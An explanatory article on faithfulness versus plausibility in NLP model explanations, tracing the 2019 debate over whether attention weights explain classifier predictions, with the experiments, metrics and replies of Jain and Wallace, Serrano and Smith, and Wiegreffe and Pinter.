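# Faithfulness and plausibility in NLP explanations, and the dispute over whether attention is explanation

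## Attention weights, rationales and the two standards

Faithfulness and plausibility are two standards for judging explanations in natural language processing (NLP). An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how a model reached its prediction, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. The distinction was central to a 2019 dispute over attention weights, which are numbers that many neural networks compute for the words of a text. Researchers often displayed these weights to show which words had decided the outcome. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that the weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation and how one tests it.

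The question matters in practice wherever somebody acts on a model's output. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a short piece for lay readers by Wiegreffe and Pinter, gives the example of a system that reads a prisoner's court documents and recommends for or against bail. If the recommendation depended on the words "white" or "black", the people responsible for the system would need to know, and an explanation that merely sounded sensible would hide this from them.

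### The classifier

Both sides of the dispute mainly used a small neural network that sorts texts into classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative. It works in four steps.

The network first replaces each of the $T$ words in the review with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for that word wherever it occurs. In most of Jain and Wallace's models the list has 300 entries.

These vectors then pass through an encoder, here a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries a state forward from each word to the next. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their states at each position $t$ into a new vector $h_t$, which depends on word $t$ and the words before and after it.

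Next, the attention module gives every $h_t$ a score $s_t$. In the "additive" version the score is

$$s_t = v^{\top}\tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q),$$

where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are parameters that the network learns and $Q$ is a query, such as the vector of the question when the task is question answering. A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(s_j)}.$$

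The weights are never negative and always sum to one. For example, if the words in an invented review, "a good movie", have scores of 0, 2 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

Last, the network averages the vectors by these weights and computes the prediction from the average:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

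Here $\theta$ holds the parameters of the final layer and $\sigma$ turns that layer's output into a probability. Training adjusts all the parameters together to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Ordinary training data doesn't mark which words deserve weight.

Two facts complicate reading $\alpha_t$ as the importance of word $t$, though that reading is understandable because each position has a single weight and the prediction depends on it. First, the weight multiplies $h_t$, a vector that can also contain information from other words. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's illustration, the vector at "movie" may owe only 80% of its content to "movie" and the rest to "the" and "good", so a heavy weight there would apply to a mixture of the three words. Second, the final layer receives only the weighted average of these vectors, so any other set of weights with the same average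 would give exactly the same prediction.

### From translation grids to heatmaps

Attention was first used in NLP for machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built a network that computes a new set of weights over the source sentence for each word of the translation. They drew the weights as a shaded grid and offered it as an intuitive way to inspect which source words went with which translated words. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the network matched "zone" with "Area", skipping the first two words, and then moved back one word at a time. In translating "the man" as "l'homme", it used both "the" and "man" to produce "l'", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it.

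Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed the weights of several models beside a reference alignment, a record of which words truly correspond. None of the models matched the reference perfectly. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) reported that attention does not always follow word alignment, and attributed the difference to weight on context words that influence the translation of the current word. So even in translation, the weights do not simply show which source word each translated word comes from.

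Classification has no reference alignment. A review in the IMDb film dataset averages 179 words and has one label, with no list of the words that "correspond" to it. Researchers still used the same display, shading each word by its weight, and the resulting heatmap looks like a list of reasons. Jain and Wallace open with a review that ends by calling the film "a waste of time". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap highlights "waste". They write that it is tempting to conclude that this word is largely responsible for the prediction.

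To show how common it was to read attention as explanation, Jain and Wallace quote Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016): "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". In the original, the sentence continues with a qualification that the claim holds at least for tasks in which the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarization. Jain and Wallace omit this qualification, and they also left such tasks out of their experiments because they considered interpretability more important in classification. The quotation is therefore weaker evidence for the common view than it looks. However, they also cite five other works that claim attention provides interpretability, and acknowledge that one of the two of them had himself presented attention this way.

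Some researchers still treated attention as explanation after the 2019 dispute. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) recounts that dispute, then offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation. It supports this use indirectly, by removing the highest-scoring sentences and checking how the predictions change.

Even if the weights were a perfect guide to importance, a heatmap would still only mark places in the input, without showing what the model does with them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two attention maps of one photograph that look essentially the same, the first as evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the second as evidence that it contains a transverse flute.

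### Rationales, saliency methods and written explanations

An extractive rationale is a subset of the input words offered as the reason for a prediction, unlike a heatmap, which shades every word to some degree. Li and colleagues describe an early rationale system by Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola, in which a separate component selects a piece of the text that leads to a similar decision as the full text.

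Saliency methods score the input words after training, and they work on models with or without attention. Some use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that such a score holds only near the given input, and that moving a single pixel in an image can change the saliency map a good deal. Other saliency methods pass a relevance score backwards through the layers, from the output to the words.

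A more direct way to measure a word's importance is to delete it. Li and colleagues recorded the resulting relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over the test sentences that contain the word. For "greatest" the score was 9.5 in a BiLSTM and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network, so the BiLSTM depended far more on that word. Some scores were negative because deleting a word can also improve a prediction, as when the BiLSTM did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without "bonehead".

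Written explanations are free text that a model produces for its own output or another model's. Lipton describes a 2016 system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second turns the first model's state into a verbal account of its strategy. The second model was trained on explanations from human players, so it learned how people justify their moves.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

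Later work most often repeats the definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They concede that their definition of faithfulness is intuitive and that the field has no formal one. For the classifier above, the "reasoning process" can only be the chain of computations from words to $\hat{y}$. Every number in that chain can be inspected, but a full printout would be useless as an explanation, and anything shorter leaves something out. Rudin likewise argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original model.

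Wiegreffe and Pinter use a weather forecast to distinguish the two standards. Asked how it knew that it would rain today, an AI system might cite ocean streams, atmospheric pressure or cloud formations, or it might answer that the god of thunder is angry. Hardly anyone would find the second answer convincing, but if the prediction did rest on that belief, the answer would be faithful, and the system's designer would need it to correct the fault. If the system cited atmospheric pressure for the same prediction, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and would satisfy users while hiding the fault from the designer.

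An explanation can also fail to convince because people can't understand it. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) gives the example of an accurate explanation in terms of high-dimensional feature vectors, which no human expert could interpret. The anger of the god of thunder is easy to understand, but whether it convinces also depends on the audience. Plausibility is always relative to the people who receive an explanation, whereas faithfulness concerns how the explanation relates to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

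They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe it shows how the model actually reached its prediction, and may base a legal decision on it.

The words "faithful" and "plausible" are older than these definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to Harrington, Morley and colleagues (1985), in *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*. That volume is about mathematical logic, so it could have supplied the phrase but hardly the idea of explaining a trained model. In machine learning, Lipton used both words in one sentence, writing that the game-playing system's written explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they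 appear". He also feared that developers who tune explanations to please their audience would produce misleading ones, deliberately or not, and he compared this with admissions decisions in which citing "leadership" or "originality" disguises discrimination.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, similarly distinguished "descriptive" from "persuasive" explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the user, as when a researcher cuts a decision tree from depth 40 to depth 10 so that people can follow it. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Herman for their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, but in their sense an explanation can be both faithful and plausible, whereas Herman's persuasive explanations by definition fall short of the best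 possible match. They keep Herman's concern that if researchers rate explanations by asking users, and users prefer what agrees with their expectations, the ratings will reward agreement with a user who is wrong.

Rudin also warned that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions without reflecting how the model makes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both factors correlate with race in the data she discusses, so someone could build a second, simpler model that "explains" the first by a rule about race and matches its predictions fairly well. That explanation would be unfaithful, because the first model never computes anything from race. The same difficulty recurs in the experiments on attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter later credited Rudin with defining explainability as a plausible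 but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision, though that wording is their paraphrase. Rudin herself objected to unfaithfulness and proposed that people stop using the word "explanation" for such approximations.

Both 2019 papers also use "plausible" in its everyday sense. When Jain and Wallace call alternative attention weights "equally plausible" as explanations, they mean that nothing in the model's output favours one set over the other, and they asked no human judges. Wiegreffe and Pinter object to an "implausibly large" amount of freedom in that experiment, meaning too much, and only towards the end of their paper do they contrast plausible explanations with faithful ones in the technical sense.

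### Kendall's τ, total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The experiments of 2019 rest on three measures. Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same words, for instance by attention weight and by gradient. It goes through every pair of words and asks whether both rankings put the same one first. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $D$ in disagreement and no ties among $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

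A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no correspondence, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. Four words form six pairs, so one disagreement gives $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so the order of the many words that hardly matter can dominate the result. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, and only 178 of them involve the word with the largest weight.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far a prediction has moved. It takes two lists of class probabilities and halves the sum of the absolute differences:

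$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |p_c - q_c|,$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities of class $c$ in the first and the second list. If the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the TVD is 0.2. It runs from 0 to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of attention weights are. It compares each set with their average $\bar{\alpha} = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

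$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same, so the JSD of identical weights is also 0. The maximum JSD is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for a text of any length, and it occurs when no word has nonzero weight in both sets. In a two-word text, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a JSD of about 0.37. JSD does not depend on what the words mean, so shifting weight from "waste" to a second "waste" later in the review counts as much as shifting it to "was".

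Jain and Wallace looked for pairs of almost entirely different attention heatmaps (a JSD near 0.69) that go with practically the same prediction (a TVD near zero).

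## Jain and Wallace's case that attention is not explanation

Jain and Wallace argue that if attention weights explain predictions, they should meet two conditions. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, such as gradients. Different weights should also produce a different prediction, because otherwise two very different heatmaps are equally plausible explanations of the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the first condition consistency and the second exclusivity. Neither held reliably in models with a BiLSTM encoder, so Jain and Wallace warn against highlighting words with large weights as "responsible for" a prediction.

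They defend these premises only briefly. They support consistency by appealing to the "face validity" of gradients and word removal as measures of importance, and they describe exclusivity as an intuitive property of explanations. Anyone who rejects exclusivity can accept the experiments based on it and still regard a heatmap as one explanation among several.

In the conference version of the paper, Jain and Wallace wrote only of explanation and transparency. In a revised version, they used the term "faithful explanation", meaning one that indicates why the model made its prediction. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk looking back on the dispute, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recall Jain's admission that he and Wallace had assumed any explanation must be faithful and had not made this clear enough. Jain and Wallace's results concern faithfulness, not plausibility.

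### Tasks and encoders

The experiments cover ten datasets. In seven of them the model sorts texts into two classes:

- single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and full-length IMDb reviews, by sentiment
- tweets, by whether they mention an adverse drug reaction
- posts from 20 Newsgroups, into baseball and hockey
- articles from AG News, into world news and business
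- hospital discharge summaries, in one dataset by whether the patient has diabetes and in another by whether an anemia is acute or chronic

Two more datasets are for question answering. In one, the model reads a CNN article and supplies a missing name. The other, bAbI, consists of very short artificial stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?". The last dataset, SNLI, is for natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

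Jain and Wallace compared three encoders. The BiLSTM can mix information from the whole text into every word's vector. The convolutional encoder mixes in only nearby words, from windows of up to seven. The averaging encoder passes each word's vector through a small layer on its own, so each vector contains information from only one word until the model averages them using the attention weights. The averaging models classified texts about as well as the BiLSTMs but did markedly worse at answering questions.

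### Agreement with gradients and word removal

To test consistency, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed, measured by total variation distance (TVD), when they deleted the word and ran the model again. They kept the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient, on the grounds that a heatmap also shows one fixed set of weights. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the attention ranking with each of the other two.

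The conference version gives these mean values for the classification tasks, with one number for each of the two classes:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | Averaging encoder, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| IMDb | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.29, 0.44 |
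| 20 Newsgroups | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.20 |
| AG News | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.30, 0.43 |
| Diabetes | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.41, 0.45 |
| Anemia | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.46, 0.47 |

If there are no ties, two rankings with a given τ put $(1+\tau)/2$ of all word pairs in the same order. For the BiLSTM, that is about 72% of pairs on IMDb but under 54% on the baseball posts, barely above the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings. The averaging encoder reaches almost 90% on the same posts. The gap also appears in the other tasks. On the second bAbI task, τ was −0.02 for the BiLSTM and 0.68 for the averaging encoder.

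The revised version reports somewhat different numbers. The BiLSTM's τ falls to 0.37 on IMDb and rises to 0.17 on the second bAbI task. The individual values are not very stable, but the averaging encoder has the higher τ on every task in both versions.

Jain and Wallace concede that how high τ should be is subjective, and that gradients and word removal are not a ground truth. Saliency methods also disagree among themselves, so a low τ does not show which of the two rankings is wrong. Their argument therefore depends on comparing τ values. On every dataset except SNLI, gradients and word removal agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. The τ between gradients and word removal was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and word removal, and about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients.

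Jain and Wallace use the same comparisons to answer the worry that irrelevant words lower Kendall's τ. They accept this weakness of the measure, but reply that such noise should lower the agreement between gradients and word removal just as much, and should also affect the averaging encoder. This is reasonable, but it assumes that irrelevant words disturb all the rankings equally, which Jain and Wallace did not test. In the revised version, they add that attention may still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words. They did not check this, because they saw no clear way to choose how many words to count or to correlate two lists that contain different words.

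Wiegreffe and Pinter, who otherwise criticize the paper, call this part convincing. They had objected to rank correlation in an earlier blog post, and they acknowledge that the revised paper addressed some of the issues they raised there.

The high agreement for the averaging encoder is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $z = \theta \cdot h_\alpha$ be the output before the function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and let $x_t$ be the input at position $t$. In the averaging encoder only $h_t$ depends on $x_t$, so with fixed weights the gradient is

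$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

The attention weight is a factor in the gradient, and the two rankings can differ only because the other factor varies from word to word. In a BiLSTM a change to word $t$ can alter every vector in the text, and the gradient becomes a sum over all positions:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

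In a BiLSTM, a word with a tiny attention weight can have a large gradient because it influences the output through positions with larger weights. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a word's weight scales its influence in an averaging model but need not in a BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect the same cause: the model computes weights from vectors that any word may have influenced, but the heatmap displays them over the original words.

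### Shuffled weights

The remaining two experiments test exclusivity. In the simpler one, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled a text's attention weights across positions and recomputed the prediction from the unchanged vectors $h_t$. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median TVD from the original prediction.

If one word in a long text has most of the attention weight, almost every shuffle moves that weight to another word. If the prediction depended on that word having the weight, the median change in the prediction should be large. For many texts it was small, even when the largest weight was high. In the review that calls the film "a waste of time", the median change was 0.006.

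In the diabetes task, however, when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes and that the predicted probability drops when those words lose attention weight. They call this result "the exception rather than the rule", but Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that random shuffling also did not reliably preserve the answers to questions about CNN articles.

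The diabetes result also shows that the two criteria can disagree. Judged by shuffling the weights, attention looks much more meaningful for positive cases than for negative ones, yet its τ with gradients was nearly the same, at 0.40 for positive cases and 0.42 for negative. One possible reason is that the discharge summaries average 1,858 words, so a few decisive words could hardly affect τ.

### Adversarial attention

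Random shuffles show what usually happens when the weights change. In the last experiment Jain and Wallace searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly the same, which they call adversarial attention. For each text they looked for $k$ new sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}],$$

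where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the original set and every new set must satisfy

$$\text{TVD}[\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})] \leq \epsilon.$$

The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance among the new sets, so that the search does not return the same alternative several times. Jain and Wallace set the threshold $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the larger number of possible answers makes the TVD more sensitive to small changes. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it and optimized by gradient steps. They then recorded the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within $\epsilon$.

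For a substantial number of texts, the JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69. A distant alternative was only slightly harder to find when one word had a high original weight, and every dataset had texts with both a high weight and a very different alternative. Diabetes was again an exception, with low JSD for positive cases and high JSD for negative ones.

Jain and Wallace's main illustration is a film review. The adversarial heatmap highlights "was" instead of "waste", but the prediction is still 0.01. A reader might conclude from it that the model classified the review as negative because of the word "was".

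Sometimes the adversarial weights suggest nearly the same explanation as the original ones. One printed example from bAbI asks where Sandra is, given the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden". Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in the printed question-answering examples, the adversarial weights highlight another occurrence of the correct word. This shift produces a large JSD. Which "garden" the model uses matters if one wants to know whether it connected the place with Sandra, but the discrepancy is much less alarming than the one between "waste" and "was".

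Jain and Wallace concede two further limits. Their search sets the adversarial weights directly, so the trained attention module may be unlikely to produce them. A prediction may also have several good explanations. Jain and Wallace maintain that a model should then highlight all of them, but accept that someone else might be satisfied with just one that is sufficient. Wiegreffe and Pinter built much of their reply on these two points. They objected that the search detaches the weights from the module that computes them, and that attention provides "an" explanation, not "the" explanation.

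### Why very different weights give the same prediction

A small calculation shows how such ties arise. In a classifier with two classes, the final layer reduces every vector to one number. Writing $z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ for the score of the vector at position $t$,

$$z = \theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t z_t.$$

The output before $\sigma$ is therefore a weighted average of word scores. These scores are separate from the scores $s_t$ that determine the attention weights.

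Suppose a text has three words with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. Attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give

$$0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.05 \times 1.9 + 0.05 \times 2.1 = 2.0.$$

Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 give

$$0 \times 2.0 + 0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \times 2.1 = 2.0.$$

The predicted probability is about 0.88 with both sets of attention weights and the TVD is zero, although the JSD between the two sets is about 0.53. A heatmap of the first set would highlight almost only the first word, and a heatmap of the second would not highlight it at all.

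If the scores are instead 2.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the first set of weights still gives 2.0, but the second gives only 0.2, and the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.55. No set of weights that avoids the first word could produce the same prediction.

For any long text, some different sets of weights give the same prediction. The weights for a 179-word review have to sum to one and their weighted average has to equal $z$, which leaves 177 independent ways to vary them (as long as none of them is zero). Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar count and find it unsurprising that the search succeeds. However, the count doesn't guarantee that the alternatives are very different, as the second example shows. How different they can be depends on the scores. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest scores, so when all the scores are close together, the prediction hardly changes whatever the weights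 are.

Contextual encoding can make the scores similar. A BiLSTM reads a review in both directions, so it can carry information about "waste" to many other positions, and training rewards only the correct final label. If the vector at "was" also encodes that the review is negative, the model can predict the label from that vector. An averaging encoder can't do this, because its vector for "was" is the same in every review.

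This limits what the exclusivity experiments can establish about individual words. Moving attention away from the position of "waste" is different from deleting "waste" from the review. The word might be decisive even though its attention weight is irrelevant, because its influence has already spread to the vectors at other positions. The experiments do undermine the inference that readers tend to draw from a heatmap, that a large weight at a position means the word there is important.

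Jain and Wallace suggest that contextual encoding likely explains their results, which they therefore consider "not terribly surprising". Their title is broader than their main findings, which both versions of the paper restrict to recurrent encoders. In the revised version, they report that attention weights in the averaging models behaved better on both criteria, and they call the ability of attention to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder. They also tested only a few kinds of attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which examines the question in models that generate text, likewise notes that the earlier studies mostly used encoder classifiers.

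### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a less demanding test at about the same time. They examined only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors by their importance to the final decision, not whether each vector still represents the word at its position. Weights that fail even this test could not be a reliable guide to the importance of the original words.

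They set one or more attention weights in a trained model to zero, scaled up the rest so that they again summed to one, and ran the final layer on the new average. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Without this scaling, the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and that alone might change the prediction.

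They trained 24 models across four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, IMDb reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. Half the models were hierarchical attention networks (HANs), which use one set of attention weights to combine words into sentence vectors and a second set to combine the sentences. The other half were "flat" attention networks (FLANs), with one set of weights over all the words. They tried both designs with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder and no encoder, and always tested the last set of attention weights.

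Serrano and Smith got fairly encouraging results from removing a single weight. Removing the vector with the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, and where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But the difference in effect was often almost zero even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent HAN for Yahoo Answers, removing the sentence with the largest weight flipped the decision in 9.2% of texts, and removing a random sentence flipped it in 1.8%. In 89.6% of texts, neither removal flipped it. That last figure ranged from 84% to 90% across all four datasets, even though most of the texts have only a handful of sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over the text, as when several sentences of a question each show that it is about sports.

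They therefore went on to remove weights one after another, from the largest downwards, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally they would have compared the number with the smallest set that flips the decision, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text. They used three other rankings for comparison:

- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest
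- the product of that gradient and the attention weight

Attention often beat the random order but fell well short of both rankings that used gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller set than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it found the smaller set for at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did.

Ranking by gradient has this advantage because the gradient shows which vectors support the decision, so removing the top-ranked ones directly weakens that support. An attention weight records how much of a vector goes into the average but not which class that vector favours. A review may have a heavily weighted sentence that counts against the predicted rating, and removing it makes the model more certain of its prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could define importance more loosely, as influence towards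 any class, and attention might do better by that standard.

In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item ranked first by attention flipped the decision more often than removing the item ranked first by gradient. So the gradient ranking's overall advantage comes mostly from texts where more than one item must be removed to flip the decision.

In the recurrent FLANs, which spread their weights over a whole text, flipping the decision often required removing a surprisingly large share of the words, whichever ranking was used. For some models and rankings, the median was close to the entire text. These figures exclude texts for which the decision never changed, even after every vector was removed. A heatmap looks concise because a few words usually get most of the weight, but many decisions stayed the same without those words and flipped only after many low-weight words were also removed. An explanation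 that needs hundreds of words would be of little use even if it were the shortest one possible.

The comparison of encoders supports the account of ties above. Flat models with a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only a word's near neighbours, changed their decisions after losing far fewer words than recurrent models did. Models without an encoder changed theirs even sooner. In the Amazon model without an encoder, only 0.5% to 12.4% of texts, depending on the ranking, lost more than half their words before the decision changed. In these models, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better.

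Some of this difference may have another cause, because random removal also flipped decisions faster in the models without encoders. Serrano and Smith take this as a sign that those models' decisions were more brittle. The models without encoders were also less accurate, so dropping the encoder to get more meaningful attention weights would mean accepting lower accuracy. Among the flat models, accuracy on Yahoo Answers was 75.5% with a recurrent encoder and 72.3% without an encoder, and on Amazon it was 56.6% and 50.2%.

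Serrano and Smith are less critical of attention than Jain and Wallace. They find that it "noisily predicts" the importance of the vectors it averages but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator", and they allow that it may be interpretable in some way other than as a ranking of importance.

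## Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak agreement between attention and gradients in BiLSTM models as evidence against attention as explanation. They raised two objections to the other experiments, in which very different attention weights left the prediction almost unchanged. They then ran four tests of their own, using the code that Jain and Wallace had released.

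### The two objections

One objection is that a trained module computes the attention weights, so they are not a "primitive" that an experimenter can set at will. The module's parameters ($v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the formula for the scores) are the same for every text, and training adjusted them together with the encoder and the final layer. The module could move weight from "waste" to "was" in one review only if its parameters changed, which would change the weights in the other reviews too. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text (4,356 searches for IMDb), and perhaps no single attention module could produce all the results.

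Summaries of the dispute can easily omit this distinction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), for instance, reports that the experiments revealed "many alternative attention weights configurations" with similar outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter count such a configuration as a real alternative only if a trained model would produce it.

The objection works well against the claim that the model might just as easily have highlighted "was", but less well against the claim that the prediction did not depend on the weight at "waste". One can test whether a part of a machine matters by changing it by hand and watching the result, even if the machine would never make that change itself. Serrano and Smith did this when they set weights to zero. If the review still gets a probability of 0.01 after nearly all the weight has moved away from "waste", the prediction did not need the weight to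 be there.

The other objection is that attention provides one explanation among many possible ones. A BiLSTM can easily produce vectors that average to the same prediction under many different weightings, but the trained model still uses one of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter see no reason why the others should make that one false or meaningless.

### Does the model need attention?

In the slides for their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three conditions that attention should meet to count as a faithful explanation. Attention should be necessary for the model to perform well, the weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should work out of context.

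To check whether the model needs attention, they trained a version of the classifier with every weight fixed at $1/T$, so that all positions in a text counted equally. They compared the two versions by F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of texts labelled positive that really are positive) with recall $R$ (the share of positive texts that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

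Fixing the weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that datasets on which a model can do without attention are poor tests of whether attention explains anything, so they dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later experiments. They kept Diabetes, Anemia, IMDb and, as a borderline case, SST.

This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but we learn more from it about the task than about any particular model. Even if a network trained with equal weights classifies news as well as one trained with attention, the one with attention may still depend heavily on its weights. The filter also excludes some of the evidence against attention, since 20 Newsgroups was the classification dataset on which attention agreed least with gradients. On Diabetes, the drop in F1 shows that attention improves the model, but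 not that the heavily weighted words are the reason for a given prediction.

### How much do the weights vary by chance?

A network's parameters start from random values determined by a number called the random seed. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce equally good models with different attention weights. Jain and Wallace had not measured this variation, so it was unclear how unusual their adversarial weights were. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the classifier with eight different seeds and compared the resulting attention weights with those of the original model.

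The weights changed surprisingly little on SST, but on Diabetes they varied a great deal in the negative cases, the patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that finding adversarial weights far from the original ones is less impressive for these patients, because retraining alone already changes the weights a lot.

The same result can count against attention as an explanation. If a new random seed changes the heatmap of a discharge summary but barely changes the prediction, the heatmap a doctor reads partly reflects the seed. The pattern also fits the conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes. When those words are missing, no other word indicates their absence, so the attention weight can fall on almost any words.

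### A whole model trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection about primitives, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the search over weights with the training of a second model. They first trained a base model $M_b$ in the usual way. They then trained an adversary $M_a$ to match the base model's predictions while giving different attention weights. For each text, training tries to minimize a loss built from the two models' predictions ($\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$) and their attention weights ($\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$):

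$$\text{loss} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b].$$

The TVD term penalizes differences between the two models' predictions. The KL term lowers the loss when the adversary's weights differ from the base model's, especially when the adversary puts weight on words that got almost none from the base model. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary is trained only to match the base model's predictions, and a higher $\lambda$ favours more distant weights but makes the match worse. The loss doesn't use the true labels. A single set of parameters produces the weights for every text, so training can't adjust the weights for each text independently.

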